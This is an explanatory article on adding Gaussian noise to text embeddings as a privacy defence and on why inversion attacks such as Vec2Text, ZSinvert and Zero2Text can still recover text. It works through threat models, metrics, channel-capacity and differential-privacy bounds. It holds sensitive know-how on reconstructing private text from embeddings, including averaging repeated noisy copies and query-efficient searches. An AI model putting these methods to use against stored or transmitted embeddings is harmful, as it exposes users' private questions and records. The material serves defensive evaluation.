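# Noise defences for text embeddings: why they can stop optimisation attacks yet fail against learned decoders, and how to test them against both

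## Text embeddings, inversion attacks and the noise defence

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A neural network called an encoder computes it, and is trained to produce similar lists for texts with related meanings. Search engines, recommendation systems and assistants built on language models store large numbers of embeddings, because a computer can compare two lists of numbers far faster than it can compare the meanings of two documents. Nobody can read a text from its embedding by eye, so many organisations have treated embeddings as safe to store or to share with an outside company, even when they would not have stored or shared the text itself.

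People can't read a text from its embedding, but a computer can often reconstruct all or part of it, which is called an inversion attack. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of a set of 32-token passages word for word (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A common defence that takes little computation is to add a little random noise to the embedding before sharing it. Search still works with a small amount of noise. Whether inversion does too depends on the attack, and published results conflict.

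### Encoders, embeddings and search

Write f for the encoder. It takes a text x and returns a vector f(x) of d numbers, and d stays the same whether x is a short question or a whole paragraph. GTR-base, an open encoder that recurs in the noise experiments, has d = 768; OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small has d = 1,536. To judge how alike two embeddings a and b are, most systems compute their cosine similarity:

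cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors.

Suppose a toy encoder with d = 2 maps the question "How do I get my money back?" to (0.6, 0.8). A company has two documents, a refund policy at (0.8, 0.6) and a page of opening hours at (0.8, −0.6). All three vectors have length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine similarity. The question's similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 with the refund policy and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 with the opening hours. The system returns the refund policy, which need not share any words with the question.

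A vector database does this at scale. It stores the embeddings of many documents, receives the embedding of a query and returns the k documents whose embeddings are closest. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model then reads those documents before it answers. The search depends only on which documents are nearest, so a small change to an embedding doesn't affect the user if the refund policy still ranks first. The noise defence relies on this tolerance for small changes. Utility is how well protected embeddings still work for their intended use.

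### Who the attacker is and what it holds

The first kind of attacker is the company that runs the search. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Embedding Transmission for End-Cloud Collaboration* (Jin, Pang and colleagues, 2026) considers a phone or laptop that encodes the user's question and sends only the embedding to a cloud provider. The provider is "honest but curious", meaning that it runs the search correctly but quietly tries to work out what the user asked. Transport encryption does not help, because the provider is the intended recipient. Computing on encrypted vectors would protect the question, but Jin and colleagues judge the extra bandwidth and delay too great for real-time use.

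The other main attacker has stolen the database. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) focuses on this case. In early December 2026, for example, Qdrant, a German company whose vector database many AI applications use, told customers that intruders had gained administrative access to part of its cloud, including credentials for systems that run customers' databases. The company has not established that anyone took data from those databases, according to *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* (Antipov, 2026), a report in the Russian security press. Antipov also points out that such a database can hold the original text fragments beside the vectors, in which case adding noise to the vectors does not protect the text.

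An attacker with physical access to the user's device could also copy the embedding from memory. *TextCrafter* (2025), which proposes a noise defence, covers this case. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) showed in experiments that a database can mark an embedding as deleted but keep it in storage, where an attacker can invert it.

All of these attackers hold the target embedding. Most published attacks also assume query access, meaning that the attacker can submit texts to the encoder and see the resulting vectors. This is realistic for open encoders and for commercial ones that anyone can rent. Query access also lets the attacker create pairs of texts and embeddings cheaply. Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding five million 70-token documents at $35 in 2023. Some attackers have only leaked pairs and cannot query the encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026)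 compares the published inversion methods and finds that each needs either access to the encoder or leaked pairs. Hiding the encoder's name gives limited protection, since the same researchers could identify it from a list of candidates by looking at which documents a search system returned.

The attacker may also know about the noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows the type of noise and either knows or measures the amount. If the service draws fresh noise for every request, the attacker can submit the same text repeatedly and measure how much the returned embeddings vary. With 768 dimensions, ten requests are enough to estimate the noise scale with a standard error of about 0.85%.

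### The noise defence

Let y be the noisy embedding, the vector that leaves the defender's hands. The defence is

y = f(x) + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The defender computes the clean embedding f(x) and adds independent Gaussian noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each of its d coordinates. The only setting is σ, the noise scale. Morris and colleagues write it as λ, and so does *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproduction of their study. Later work often uses σ = 0.01, following Morris and colleagues' finding that this much noise hardly reduces search quality.

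What an attacker can do depends on who adds the noise and when. In Jin and colleagues' setting, the user's device adds it after encoding and before sending. A company that fills a rented database can do the same before it uploads its documents. In both cases, an attacker who knows the encoder may be able to run a copy without the noise, and Zhang and colleagues assume that it can. Wang and colleagues study a stricter arrangement, in which the service that runs the encoder adds noise to every vector it releases, including the embeddings of the attacker's own training texts. The attacker can reduce the noise in those embeddings by submitting the same text repeatedly and averaging the results, but it has only one noisy vector for the hidden text and cannot request another.

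One advantage of noise is that the defender has no key to guard. Other proposed defences rotate all embeddings by a secret matrix or multiply them by a secret number. In the *Ghost Vectors* experiments, an attacker who read the matrix from the server's configuration files undid the rotation and recovered about as much text as from unprotected vectors. The secret number is weaker still, because rescaling every vector to a standard length cancels it, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out. Random noise leaves an attacker no comparable secret to steal, provided that the defender keeps no copy of the clean embedding. The cloud provider also doesn't have to change how it searches.

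### Two families of attack

An optimisation attack inverts an embedding by searching for a matching text. It proposes texts, embeds them with the encoder and keeps or revises those whose embeddings are closest to the target. It relies on the assumption that texts with nearly the same embedding have nearly the same content. The attack must be able to query the encoder while it runs, but it does not require training a model for that encoder. ZSinvert, by Zhang and colleagues, is an optimisation attack.

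A learned decoder is a generative language model that an attacker trains on many pairs of texts and embeddings until it can write the text directly from the embedding. Once trained, it takes only the target embedding as input and generates text without comparing candidates. The text it can recover depends on its training pairs, including whether their embeddings contained noise.

Vec2Text, by Morris and colleagues, combines a learned decoder with a correction loop, which repeatedly revises the guess by comparing its embedding with the target. Because it has both parts, Jin and colleagues count it as optimisation, while *Shadow Queries* groups it with the generative models.

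Attackers in each family can also be static or adaptive. A static attacker takes a method built for clean embeddings and runs it unchanged on protected ones. An adaptive attacker designs or retrains its method with knowledge of the defence. Morris and colleagues tested noise against a static attacker, a Vec2Text model trained only on clean embeddings, and warned that training with noise might help it recover. A low score for a static attacker shows that the defence broke one existing tool, but it is much weaker evidence that the text cannot be recovered.

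### Scoring a reconstruction

Most studies score an attack by how many words the reconstruction shares with the original. Exact match is the percentage of texts that the attack recovers completely. Token F1 ignores word order. Precision is the share of the reconstruction's tokens that occur in the original, recall is the share of the original's tokens that occur in the reconstruction, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). ROUGE-L applies the same formula to the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU uses the shares of the reconstruction's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also occur in the original. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, lowered if the reconstruction is shorter than the original.

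*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) gives an example that is easy to score by hand. The original is "What are the best practices for managing a remote team?" and the reconstruction is "What are some best practices for managing a remote team?" Ignoring the question mark, each has ten words and they differ in one, so exact match is zero. Precision and recall are both 9/10, so token F1 is 0.9, as is ROUGE-L. For BLEU, the matches are 9 of 10 single words, 7 of 9 consecutive pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 4 of 7 four-word sequences. The product of those fractions is 0.25, and the BLEU score is its fourth root, 0.71.

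In another of their illustrations, the original text is "What are the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults?" and the attack returns "What are the symptoms of type 2 diabetes and how is it treated?" Calculated the same way, token F1 is 0.56 and BLEU is only 0.28, yet the reconstruction reveals which disease the user was asking about. Morris and colleagues likewise caution that the low BLEU scores in their own noise results do not rule out coarser inferences, such as the clinical area of a note.

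Comparing scores across studies also requires care. Some authors report them on a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100. Some compute BLEU for each sentence, while others pool the whole test set.

The usual measure of utility is NDCG@10, normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten search results. Each relevant document contributes its relevance divided by log₂(rank + 1), and the total is divided by the total for a perfect ordering. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0 when it ranks below tenth. Jin and colleagues instead state their utility goal as the share of the clean embedding's top k results that the protected embedding still retrieves.

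### Inversion of current commercial encoders

The 2023 attack results were for encoders that are now old. In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes updated the results by training Vec2Text models for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. The attacker could query the encoders and had clean embeddings. Training the model for the OpenAI encoder took about 61 hours on five GPUs. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long, with up to five rounds of correction. The table gives the exact-match rates in per cent, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

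| Text category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

An attacker with modest equipment recovered nearly half of the short health questions in full from the embeddings of a widely available commercial encoder. This figure does not carry over to medical records, because the questions were prompts containing words such as "symptom" or "doctor", and many follow stock patterns that a language model might partly guess. Elaasar and Lopes ran no control without the embedding, so they cannot tell how much the model guessed. They also trained each model once, reported no confidence intervals, tried only one kind of attack and did not test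 noise. A more thorough attack might recover more, since theirs used only five rounds of correction, while Morris and colleagues used 50 rounds and a wider search to reach 92%. In an older test by Morris and colleagues on clinical notes with invented names, which are closer to real patient data, Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names from GTR embeddings.

### Conflicting results under noise

Those who did test it disagree about which attacks it stops. Jin and colleagues report that noise at a level of 0.01 defeats optimisation attacks, which they take to include Vec2Text, while learned decoders keep working. But Zhang and colleagues found that ZSinvert, which searches for the text instead of training a decoder for the target encoder, still reached a token F1 of about 54 out of 100 on GTR embeddings at σ = 0.01, roughly its score without noise. They concluded that Gaussian noise is not an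 effective defence against it. Wang and colleagues then ran ZSinvert on GTR embeddings with the same σ but different test texts. It scored 15, while a Vec2Text model they had trained on noisy embeddings scored 58.

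## What noise changes in an embedding and what it leaves readable

The studies that disagree used noise of nominally the same size, σ = 0.01. This is the typical size of the noise in one coordinate, but attackers and search engines use all the coordinates together. The strength of the defence therefore also depends on the number of coordinates and the norm of the clean vector.

### How far noise moves a vector

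The noisy embedding is y = z + ε, where z = f(x) is the clean embedding and ε is the noise vector. The squared length of ε is the sum of its d squared coordinates, each of which averages σ², so its length is about σ√d, or 0.277 for d = 768 and σ = 0.01. The length varies little between draws because large and small coordinates average out. Its standard deviation is only 0.007, so the noisy embedding almost always lies between 0.26 and 0.30 away from the clean one.

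The direction of the noise is random, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, the noisy embedding has a length of about √(‖z‖² + σ²d). Its cosine similarity with the clean embedding is then

cos(z, y) ≈ 1 / √(1 + σ²d / ‖z‖²).

For a clean embedding of length 1, the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy versions is 0.964, an angle of about 15 degrees. At the same σ, noise moves embeddings with more dimensions further. Elaasar and Lopes used unit-length embeddings from OpenAI (1,536 dimensions) and Mistral (1,024 dimensions). Noise at σ = 0.01 would shift these by 0.39 and 0.32, and lower the cosines to 0.931 and 0.952.

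### Why search still works

A search engine scores the noisy query y against a document's unit-length embedding u as u · y = u · z + u · ε, so only the part of the noise that points along u affects the score. That part is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the embedding has. At σ = 0.01, the whole vector moves by 0.277, but its score against any one document moves by only about 0.01. Cosine similarity also divides every document's score by the length of y, but this doesn't change the ranking because the length is the same for all of them.

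Noise swaps two documents in the ranking only when their scores are close. Suppose two documents score 0.72 and 0.70 against the clean query and have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other. Adding noise with σ = 0.01 to the query changes the gap between their scores by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖u₁ − u₂‖ = 0.01 × 0.632 = 0.0063. The original gap of 0.02 is more than three times that, so the order flips about once in 1,300 queries. At σ = 0.1 it flips 38% of the time, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that this much noise makes embeddings unusable. Noise on the stored documents causes more swaps than noise on the query, because each document has its own independent error and the errors no longer partly cancel. In the same example at σ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the gap rises to σ√2 = 0.014, and the chance of a swap rises to about 8%.

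The same arithmetic shows that noise at σ = 0.01 hardly hides which of two known candidates is the true text if the attacker can embed both without noise. Suppose the candidates are the true text and a close paraphrase, and their clean embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.99, which puts them 0.141 apart. If the attacker picks whichever is nearer to the noisy embedding y, it errs only when the noise moves y more than halfway towards the paraphrase. That requires a shift of 0.071 in one particular direction, or seven standard deviations, which has a probability below one in a trillion. The attacker's difficulty is finding the true text to include among the candidates.

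### The same σ on different encoders

These figures assume embeddings of length 1. Most text encoders produce such embeddings, according to *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025), but some do not. Wang and colleagues, whose denoising attack targets noisy embeddings, report the average cosine between clean and noisy vectors at σ = 0.01. It is 0.918 for GTR-base and 0.966 for GTE-base, another open encoder with 768 dimensions. If both encoders produced unit-length vectors, both cosines would be close to 0.964. Solving the cosine formula for the length gives

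‖z‖ = σ√d · c / √(1 − c²),

where c is the cosine. The implied lengths are about 0.64 for GTR-base and 1.04 for GTE-base. These are calculations from the published averages, and Wang and colleagues do not give them as measurements.

The noise is thus 43% as long as the clean vector for GTR-base but 27% for GTE-base. To disturb GTE-base as much as σ = 0.01 disturbs GTR-base, a defender would need σ = 0.016. Comparing attacks on the two encoders at the same σ therefore mixes a difference between encoders with a difference in relative noise. Two experiments on GTR-base at the same σ can also differ in relative noise if only one rescales the vectors to length 1 before adding noise. The cosine that Wang and colleagues report implies that they did not rescale. Differences in rescaling could contribute to disagreements such as the one over ZSinvert. Studies could avoid the ambiguity by reporting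 σ/‖z‖ or the average cosine between clean and noisy embeddings.

The problem is worse for defences that use other kinds of scaling. *DeepInvert* (2026), an attack on language models that receive obfuscated inputs, notes that such defences normalise their vectors in several ways before adding noise, so the effective noise level varies substantially. One method scales a vector so that the absolute values of its coordinates add to 1. If the 768 coordinates have a roughly Gaussian spread, the scaled vector has a Euclidean length of only 0.045. Noise at σ = 0.01 would then be six times as long as the vector, and the cosine would fall to 0.16. Another method stretches the coordinates to fill the range from 0 to 1, which makes noise at the same σ almost negligible.

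### How much information can get through

We can treat the noisy embedding as a communication channel in which the text determines the embedding z and the attacker receives z plus noise. Information theory limits how much any attack can reveal about z. This limit is measured in bits, and n bits are enough to single out one of 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities.

If the clean embedding has length 1, its squared coordinates average 1/d, while the noise in each coordinate has variance σ². A Gaussian channel can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise) bits per coordinate. Over all d coordinates, the limit is

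(d/2) · log₂(1 + 1/(dσ²)).

For d = 768, the limit is about 1,460 bits at σ = 0.01 and 68 bits at σ = 0.1. GTR-base's vectors are shorter, which lowers the limit at σ = 0.01 to about 1,020 bits.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token takes at most log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits to specify, so 479 bits are enough to specify any 32-token text, even random nonsense. Ordinary English needs fewer because earlier words make later ones easier to predict. At σ = 0.01, the limit on what the noisy embedding can carry is about three times 479 bits, so this argument does not rule out perfect recovery. The limit falls to 479 bits at σ ≈ 0.031, and above that no attacker could reliably recover random 32-token sequences. At σ = 0.1, the limit is 2.1 bits per token, so an attacker could recover most texts exactly only if its knowledge of the language already left very little uncertainty about them.

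An upper limit does not show that an attacker can recover the text. The formula assumes that clean embeddings spread evenly in all 768 directions. If they varied in only 100 directions, the limit at σ = 0.01 would be 333 bits. Many encoders also give all their embeddings a shared component, the "mean bias" that *Correcting Mean Bias* sets out to remove, which adds to each vector's length without distinguishing one text from another. Some of the information may concern topic or tone without identifying the exact words, and two texts with the same clean embedding cannot be told apart from the vector. Even when the vector contains the information, an attacker needs a practical way to extract it.

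The channel formula also shows why the cosine is a poor measure of leakage. At σ = 0.01, a unit-length embedding with 1,536 dimensions has a lower cosine than one with 768, but its limit on recoverable information is higher, at about 2,230 bits. The longer noise vector lowers the cosine, but twice as many coordinates carry information.

These limits apply to a single noisy copy. If a phone sends the same question repeatedly with fresh noise each time, the provider can average the copies. Averaging a hundred copies reduces σ from 0.01 to 0.001, which raises the limit for 768 dimensions to about 3,970 bits.

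### What differential privacy promises at σ = 0.01

Papers on embedding defences often connect added noise with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about how much an output can reveal. Jin and colleagues say that perturbation methods for text usually rely on it, and Wang and colleagues use it to introduce Gaussian noise. But almost any amount of Gaussian noise satisfies the definition for some choice of parameters, so whether the guarantee is useful depends on the parameter values.

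A random procedure M is (epsilon, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs x and x′ and every set of outputs E,

P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ exp(epsilon) · P[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Here epsilon is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the noise vector ε. When epsilon and δ are small, the output looks almost the same for both neighbouring inputs, so it is hard to tell which one the user had. In local differential privacy, the user protects a single text before sending it, and any two texts count as neighbours.

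The calculation needs the greatest possible distance between two clean embeddings, written Δ. For unit-length vectors, Δ = 2, the distance between vectors that point in opposite directions. A widely used formula then sets σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / epsilon. With σ = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it appears to give an epsilon of about 970. But the proof of this formula covers only values of epsilon below 1, as Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, emphasise. They derived an exact condition that holds for every epsilon:

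Φ(Δ/2σ − epsilon·σ/Δ) − exp(epsilon) · Φ(−Δ/2σ − epsilon·σ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most t. Solving it for the same σ and δ gives an epsilon of about 20,850. Choosing a larger δ barely helps. Balle and Wang also proved that epsilon must be at least Δ²/(2σ²), here 20,000, for any δ up to nearly one half.

An epsilon of 20,850 allows an output to be e^20,850 times as likely for one text as for another, and that factor has about 9,000 digits. A differential privacy guarantee this weak gives no reason to expect an attack to fail, although it does not prove that one will succeed. The next table gives epsilon for other noise scales, for unit-length embeddings with 768 dimensions and δ = 10⁻⁵.

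| σ | Length of noise | Cosine with clean embedding | Information limit (bits) | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.9996 | 3,970 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.277 | 0.964 | 1,460 | 20,850 |
| 0.1 | 2.77 | 0.339 | 68 | 284 |
| 1 | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.7 | 10 |

Even an epsilon of 10, which is large by the usual standards, requires σ = 1. The noise is then 28 times as long as the embedding, and search scores that should lie between −1 and 1 have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. This conflict between privacy and usefulness extends beyond Gaussian noise. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) cites a proof by Carlini and colleagues that no encoding can make all inputs nearly indistinguishable and remain highly useful. A search engine has to tell a question about refunds from one about opening hours, but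 local differential privacy requires the two to be nearly indistinguishable.

### Guarantees that weaken with distance

Metric differential privacy relaxes this requirement by letting the protection depend on the distance D between two inputs. It replaces exp(ε) with exp(ε · D) and usually sets δ to zero. Texts with similar embeddings must then produce similar outputs, while unrelated texts may remain distinguishable.

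Du, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Sanitizing Sentence Embeddings (and Labels) for Local Differential Privacy*, applied this idea to unit-length embeddings from BERT, an older language model. One mechanism adds noise whose probability falls exponentially with its length, then rescales the result to length 1. The other replaces the embedding with a random unit-length vector, whose probability falls exponentially with its angle from the original. At epsilon = 10, the angle-based mechanism makes any output at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely for one text as for another whose embedding is 0.1 radians away. For texts with perpendicular embeddings, the limit is about 6.6 million times, so the guarantee does little to hide the difference between two topics.

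The noise is very large in high dimensions. In the additive mechanism, its average length is d/epsilon, which is 77 for d = 768 and epsilon = 10. Du and colleagues trained a classifier on embeddings with this much noise to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Its accuracy was 51% with the angle-based mechanism and 55% with the additive one, compared with 92% without noise and 50% for random guessing. They then trained a linear map to compress the embeddings to 16 dimensions before adding the noise, and a second map to restore the original size afterwards. Accuracy returned to 92% for both mechanisms.

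This is good evidence that a formally protected embedding can still work for a simple task, because a yes-or-no judgement requires very little of the information in it. Finding one document among millions requires much more, and Du and colleagues did not test search. They also report that very small dimensions, such as fewer than ten, noticeably reduced accuracy on a few tasks that were more complicated. They had no modern inversion attack to test against, so they relied on an earlier result in which inversion of deep-layer embeddings almost failed even without noise. But later that year, Vec2Text recovered most short passages from clean embeddings.

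Noise small enough for search to keep working falls far outside this range. The additive mechanism would need an epsilon of about 2,770 to produce noise of length 0.277 in 768 dimensions. At that epsilon, the probability of a given output could differ by a factor of e^277 between two texts whose embeddings are only 0.1 apart.

An epsilon value is also meaningless without its distance measure. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) warns that values are not comparable across different distances, normalisations and units. It reports ROUGE-L scores below 0.25 for inversion attacks on its own system even at epsilon = 75. That system sends a sequence of noisy vectors, and at this setting its formal bound on the probability ratio is e^150 if only one vector differs. A bound that large guarantees almost nothing, so the low scores are evidence only about the attacks tested. *STAMP*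 (2026), which protects individual tokens, measures distance along the unit sphere and adds noise only to a vector's direction, so its epsilon is on a different scale.

Some defences change the distance used in the privacy guarantee. In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) let the user choose what to hide, such as names or illnesses. They train a mask to find which coordinates reveal it, then add more noise to those coordinates and less to the others. The mechanism satisfies metric differential privacy for a distance that weights each coordinate differently. Tsai and colleagues call this guarantee equivalent, up to constant factors, to that of evenly spread noise, but the constants can be very large. Where the mask is zero, their settings leave a variance weight of one millionth, and the effective epsilon for ordinary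 distance along that coordinate can be 1,000 times the stated one. If the mask misses a coordinate that helps reveal a name, the guarantee there is far weaker than the stated epsilon implies.

Metric differential privacy also relies on the encoder's distances as a measure of similarity. Hwang and colleagues object that these distances often have no interpretable meaning. If an encoder places two diagnoses far apart, the guarantee allows an attacker to distinguish them, however sensitive the difference is.

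### Bounds on any attacker's error

In *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead ask how accurately anyone could reconstruct the input. They assume the attacker knows everything about the encoder except the random noise. Fisher information measures how sharply the distribution of the output responds to a small change in the input. For an encoder with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it is JᵀJ/σ², where the matrix J holds the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. Halving σ therefore quadruples the Fisher information.

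Let F be the average Fisher information per input coordinate. A classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, puts the mean squared error of the reconstruction at 1/F or more. But it covers only unbiased attackers, whose errors average out to zero for every possible input. Real attackers are biased, because they know what inputs usually look like and lean towards plausible ones. An attack that uses a language model does this all the time. Maeng and colleagues therefore used the van Trees inequality, which covers any attacker:

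average squared error ≥ 1 / (F + P).

P measures how much the attacker knows before it sees the embedding. Suppose the secret is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the defender releases it with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Then F = 4 and P = 1. An unbiased attacker has an error of at least 0.25. An attacker who knows the distribution can multiply the released value by 0.8, which pulls it towards the mean, and reduce the error to 0.2, the lowest any method can reach.

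Balle and Wang recommend the same kind of shrinking to defenders, as a way to make noisy outputs more accurate without weakening differential privacy. Attackers can use it too, and how much it helps them depends on what they know about the clean embeddings. If clean unit-length embeddings spread evenly in all 768 directions, shrinking removes only about 7% of the squared error at σ = 0.01. If attackers know that the clean embeddings all lie in a particular 100-dimensional subspace, they can discard the noise in the other 668 dimensions, which reduces the distance to the clean embedding from 0.277 to 0.1.

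In experiments on artificial Gaussian data, attackers with prior knowledge reconstructed inputs with less error than the Cramér–Rao bound allows, but the van Trees bound held. For real images, the prior has to be estimated, and the van Trees bound sometimes failed. Maeng and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, when they smoothed the images only slightly before the test. They attribute the failure to a poor estimate of the prior. The van Trees bound also applies only to the average error, so individual inputs can be easier to reconstruct than it suggests.

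Hwang and colleagues tightened the bound by treating each direction of the input separately. Suppose an encoder preserves one direction very well, with a Fisher information of 100, and almost discards another, with 0.01, while the prior contributes 1 to each. The older bound averages the information first and gives an error of at least 0.02. The newer one calculates a bound for each direction and then averages them, which gives 0.5. The older result makes the input look easy to reconstruct, although one of its two directions is almost lost. The newer bound can be useful even without noise, if the encoder consistently discards some directions. In tests on images, it held against both an optimisation attack and a trained neural network.

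Neither bound applies directly to the words of a text. Both require inputs that vary continuously, because the Fisher information depends on small changes, and words don't change into one another by small steps. Maeng and colleagues ran a text experiment with DistilBERT, a small language model, in which the user's device computed the first layers and sent their noisy output to a server. The attacker estimated the vector that represents each token and then chose the closest token in the vocabulary. The attacker's success fell as the noise increased. However, a limit on squared error is weak protection for text when the attacker can choose the closest token. An estimate can be some distance from the true vector and still be closer to the right token than to any other, and the attacker then recovers the word exactly.

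## Optimisation attacks: searching for a text whose embedding matches

An optimisation attack treats inversion as a search problem. The attacker has a noisy embedding y and can query the encoder f, and looks for

x̂ = argmax cos(f(x), y) over all texts x,

the text whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as y. Without noise, the true text scores a perfect 1. With noise at σ = 0.01 on a unit-length embedding of 768 dimensions, it scores only about 0.964, but it still wins if every other text scores less.

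An attacker cannot try every text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10¹⁴⁴ sequences of 32 tokens. A computer that embedded a trillion of them per second would need about 10¹³² seconds to finish. Practical attacks therefore examine only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. They can fail because a wrong text matches the noisy embedding better than the true one does, or because the search never reaches the true text.

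### Early searches with gradients

An attacker who has a copy of the encoder's parameters can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the embedding. Words can't change by small steps, so the attack in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) let each position hold a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. It used gradient descent to adjust the weights until the mixture's embedding was close to the target, then kept the word with the largest weight at each position.

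They tested this on clean embeddings and scored the recovered words without regard to order. F1 was 56.7 out of 100 for a recurrent network and 35.6 for a three-layer transformer, but only 0.87 for BERT, which has twelve layers. They suggest that the embeddings of deep networks are more abstract, so the search finds synonyms and related words instead of the originals. They then trained a linear map from BERT's embedding to the average of the input's word vectors and looked for a small set of words with that average, which raised F1 to 49.7. The map needed training data from the encoder, and both versions of the attack needed the encoder's parameters, which an attacker who can only submit queries does not have.

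### How ZSinvert searches

ZSinvert, by Zhang and colleagues, replaces gradients with a language model and needs only query access. It starts by giving the language model an open-ended prompt, and the model proposes likely next tokens. The attack appends each token to the text so far, embeds the result and calculates its cosine with y. It keeps the few partial texts with the highest cosines, called the beam, and extends them in the next step.

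Suppose the hidden text is "How do I get my money back?" and the beam holds "How can I" and "Where is the". The language model proposes "get" and "find" for the first, and "refund" and "nearest" for the second. The attack embeds all four extensions. If "How can I get" and "Where is the refund" have the highest cosine similarity to the hidden text's embedding, they form the next beam. The language model, which has no access to that embedding, restricts the search to plausible English, and the encoder's scores select among its proposals.

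The first pass usually gives a rough text, called the seed, which may have the right topic but the wrong wording. ZSinvert then prompts the language model to paraphrase the seed and repeats the beam search. Because the seed has roughly the right content, the model's likely next tokens now include more of the original words. The best result becomes the seed for another round.

Finally, a separate model corrects the text. Zhang and colleagues trained this model before the attack, and, unlike Vec2Text's models, it does not need retraining for each encoder. Raelijohn and colleagues list ZSinvert as needing no training, which is true only of the search.

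The language model matters because a text can have a high cosine and still be nonsense. In a study of attacks on search engines, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) give an example. For a document beginning "Interest payments You can make loans to people", their method found the text "you. to to to money to taxes. taxes tax.", which has a similar embedding under the encoder they attacked. Without a check on fluency, a search that maximised cosine could stop at a text like this, even with no noise.

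### Zero2Text

A beam search can use thousands of queries, which costs money and may attract the provider's attention. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of queries by scoring most candidates on the attacker's own computer. At each step, a small language model proposes up to 1,000 varied next tokens. The attacker embeds the extended texts with a freely available encoder and uses a linear map W to estimate what the target encoder would return. The attacker then sends only the most promising candidates to the target encoder.

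The answers to those queries improve W. If the rows of E are the attacker's own embeddings and the rows of Ẽ are the target encoder's embeddings of the same texts, then

W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ EᵀẼ.

This is ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty λ that keeps the entries of W small. The attack refits W after each step for the one text it is trying to recover. It puts the language model's score for the new token and the cosine with the target on a common scale, then ranks candidates by the sum. It gives the cosine more weight as W becomes more accurate.

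On average, Zero2Text sent 2,180 texts to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small for each medical passage it attacked. These texts totalled only about 14,000 tokens because most were short fragments. The reconstructions had a ROUGE-L score of 25.6 out of 100, far from word-for-word recovery. In one example, the original text described BACnet as a communication protocol for building automation. The attack recovered the name and the subject but not the original sentence, producing a reconstruction that began "This is a BACnet protocol, used in building automation systems".

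Kim and colleagues report much higher scores for their search method than for Vec2Text, but they trained Vec2Text on only 1,000 pairs from unrelated text, while it normally trains on millions. Their comparison therefore shows that searching works better when training data is scarce, but not that it is generally stronger than training a decoder.

### Can noise make a wrong text win?

Suppose the attacker can embed both the true text x and a rival x′ without noise, and the two embeddings have the same length. The rival has the higher cosine with y only if the noise pushes y past the midpoint between them, so

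P(rival wins) = Φ(−‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / 2σ).

Two unit-length embeddings with cosine similarity c are √(2(1 − c)) apart. The table gives the rival's chance of winning for several values of c. The middle column uses the length of 0.64 implied by the published figures for GTR-base.

| Cosine between true text and rival | σ = 0.01, length 1 | σ = 0.01, length 0.64 | σ = 0.1, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
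| 0.9 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 1.3% |
| 0.99 | below 1 in a trillion | 3 in a million | 24% |
| 0.999 | 1.3% | 8% | 41% |
| 0.9999 | 24% | 33% | 47% |

Noise with σ = 0.01 makes the true text hard to distinguish only from texts with nearly identical embeddings. This may give the user little protection, since those texts might differ from the true one only in punctuation or a synonym. They could also differ in a name or a number, if such details barely change the embedding.

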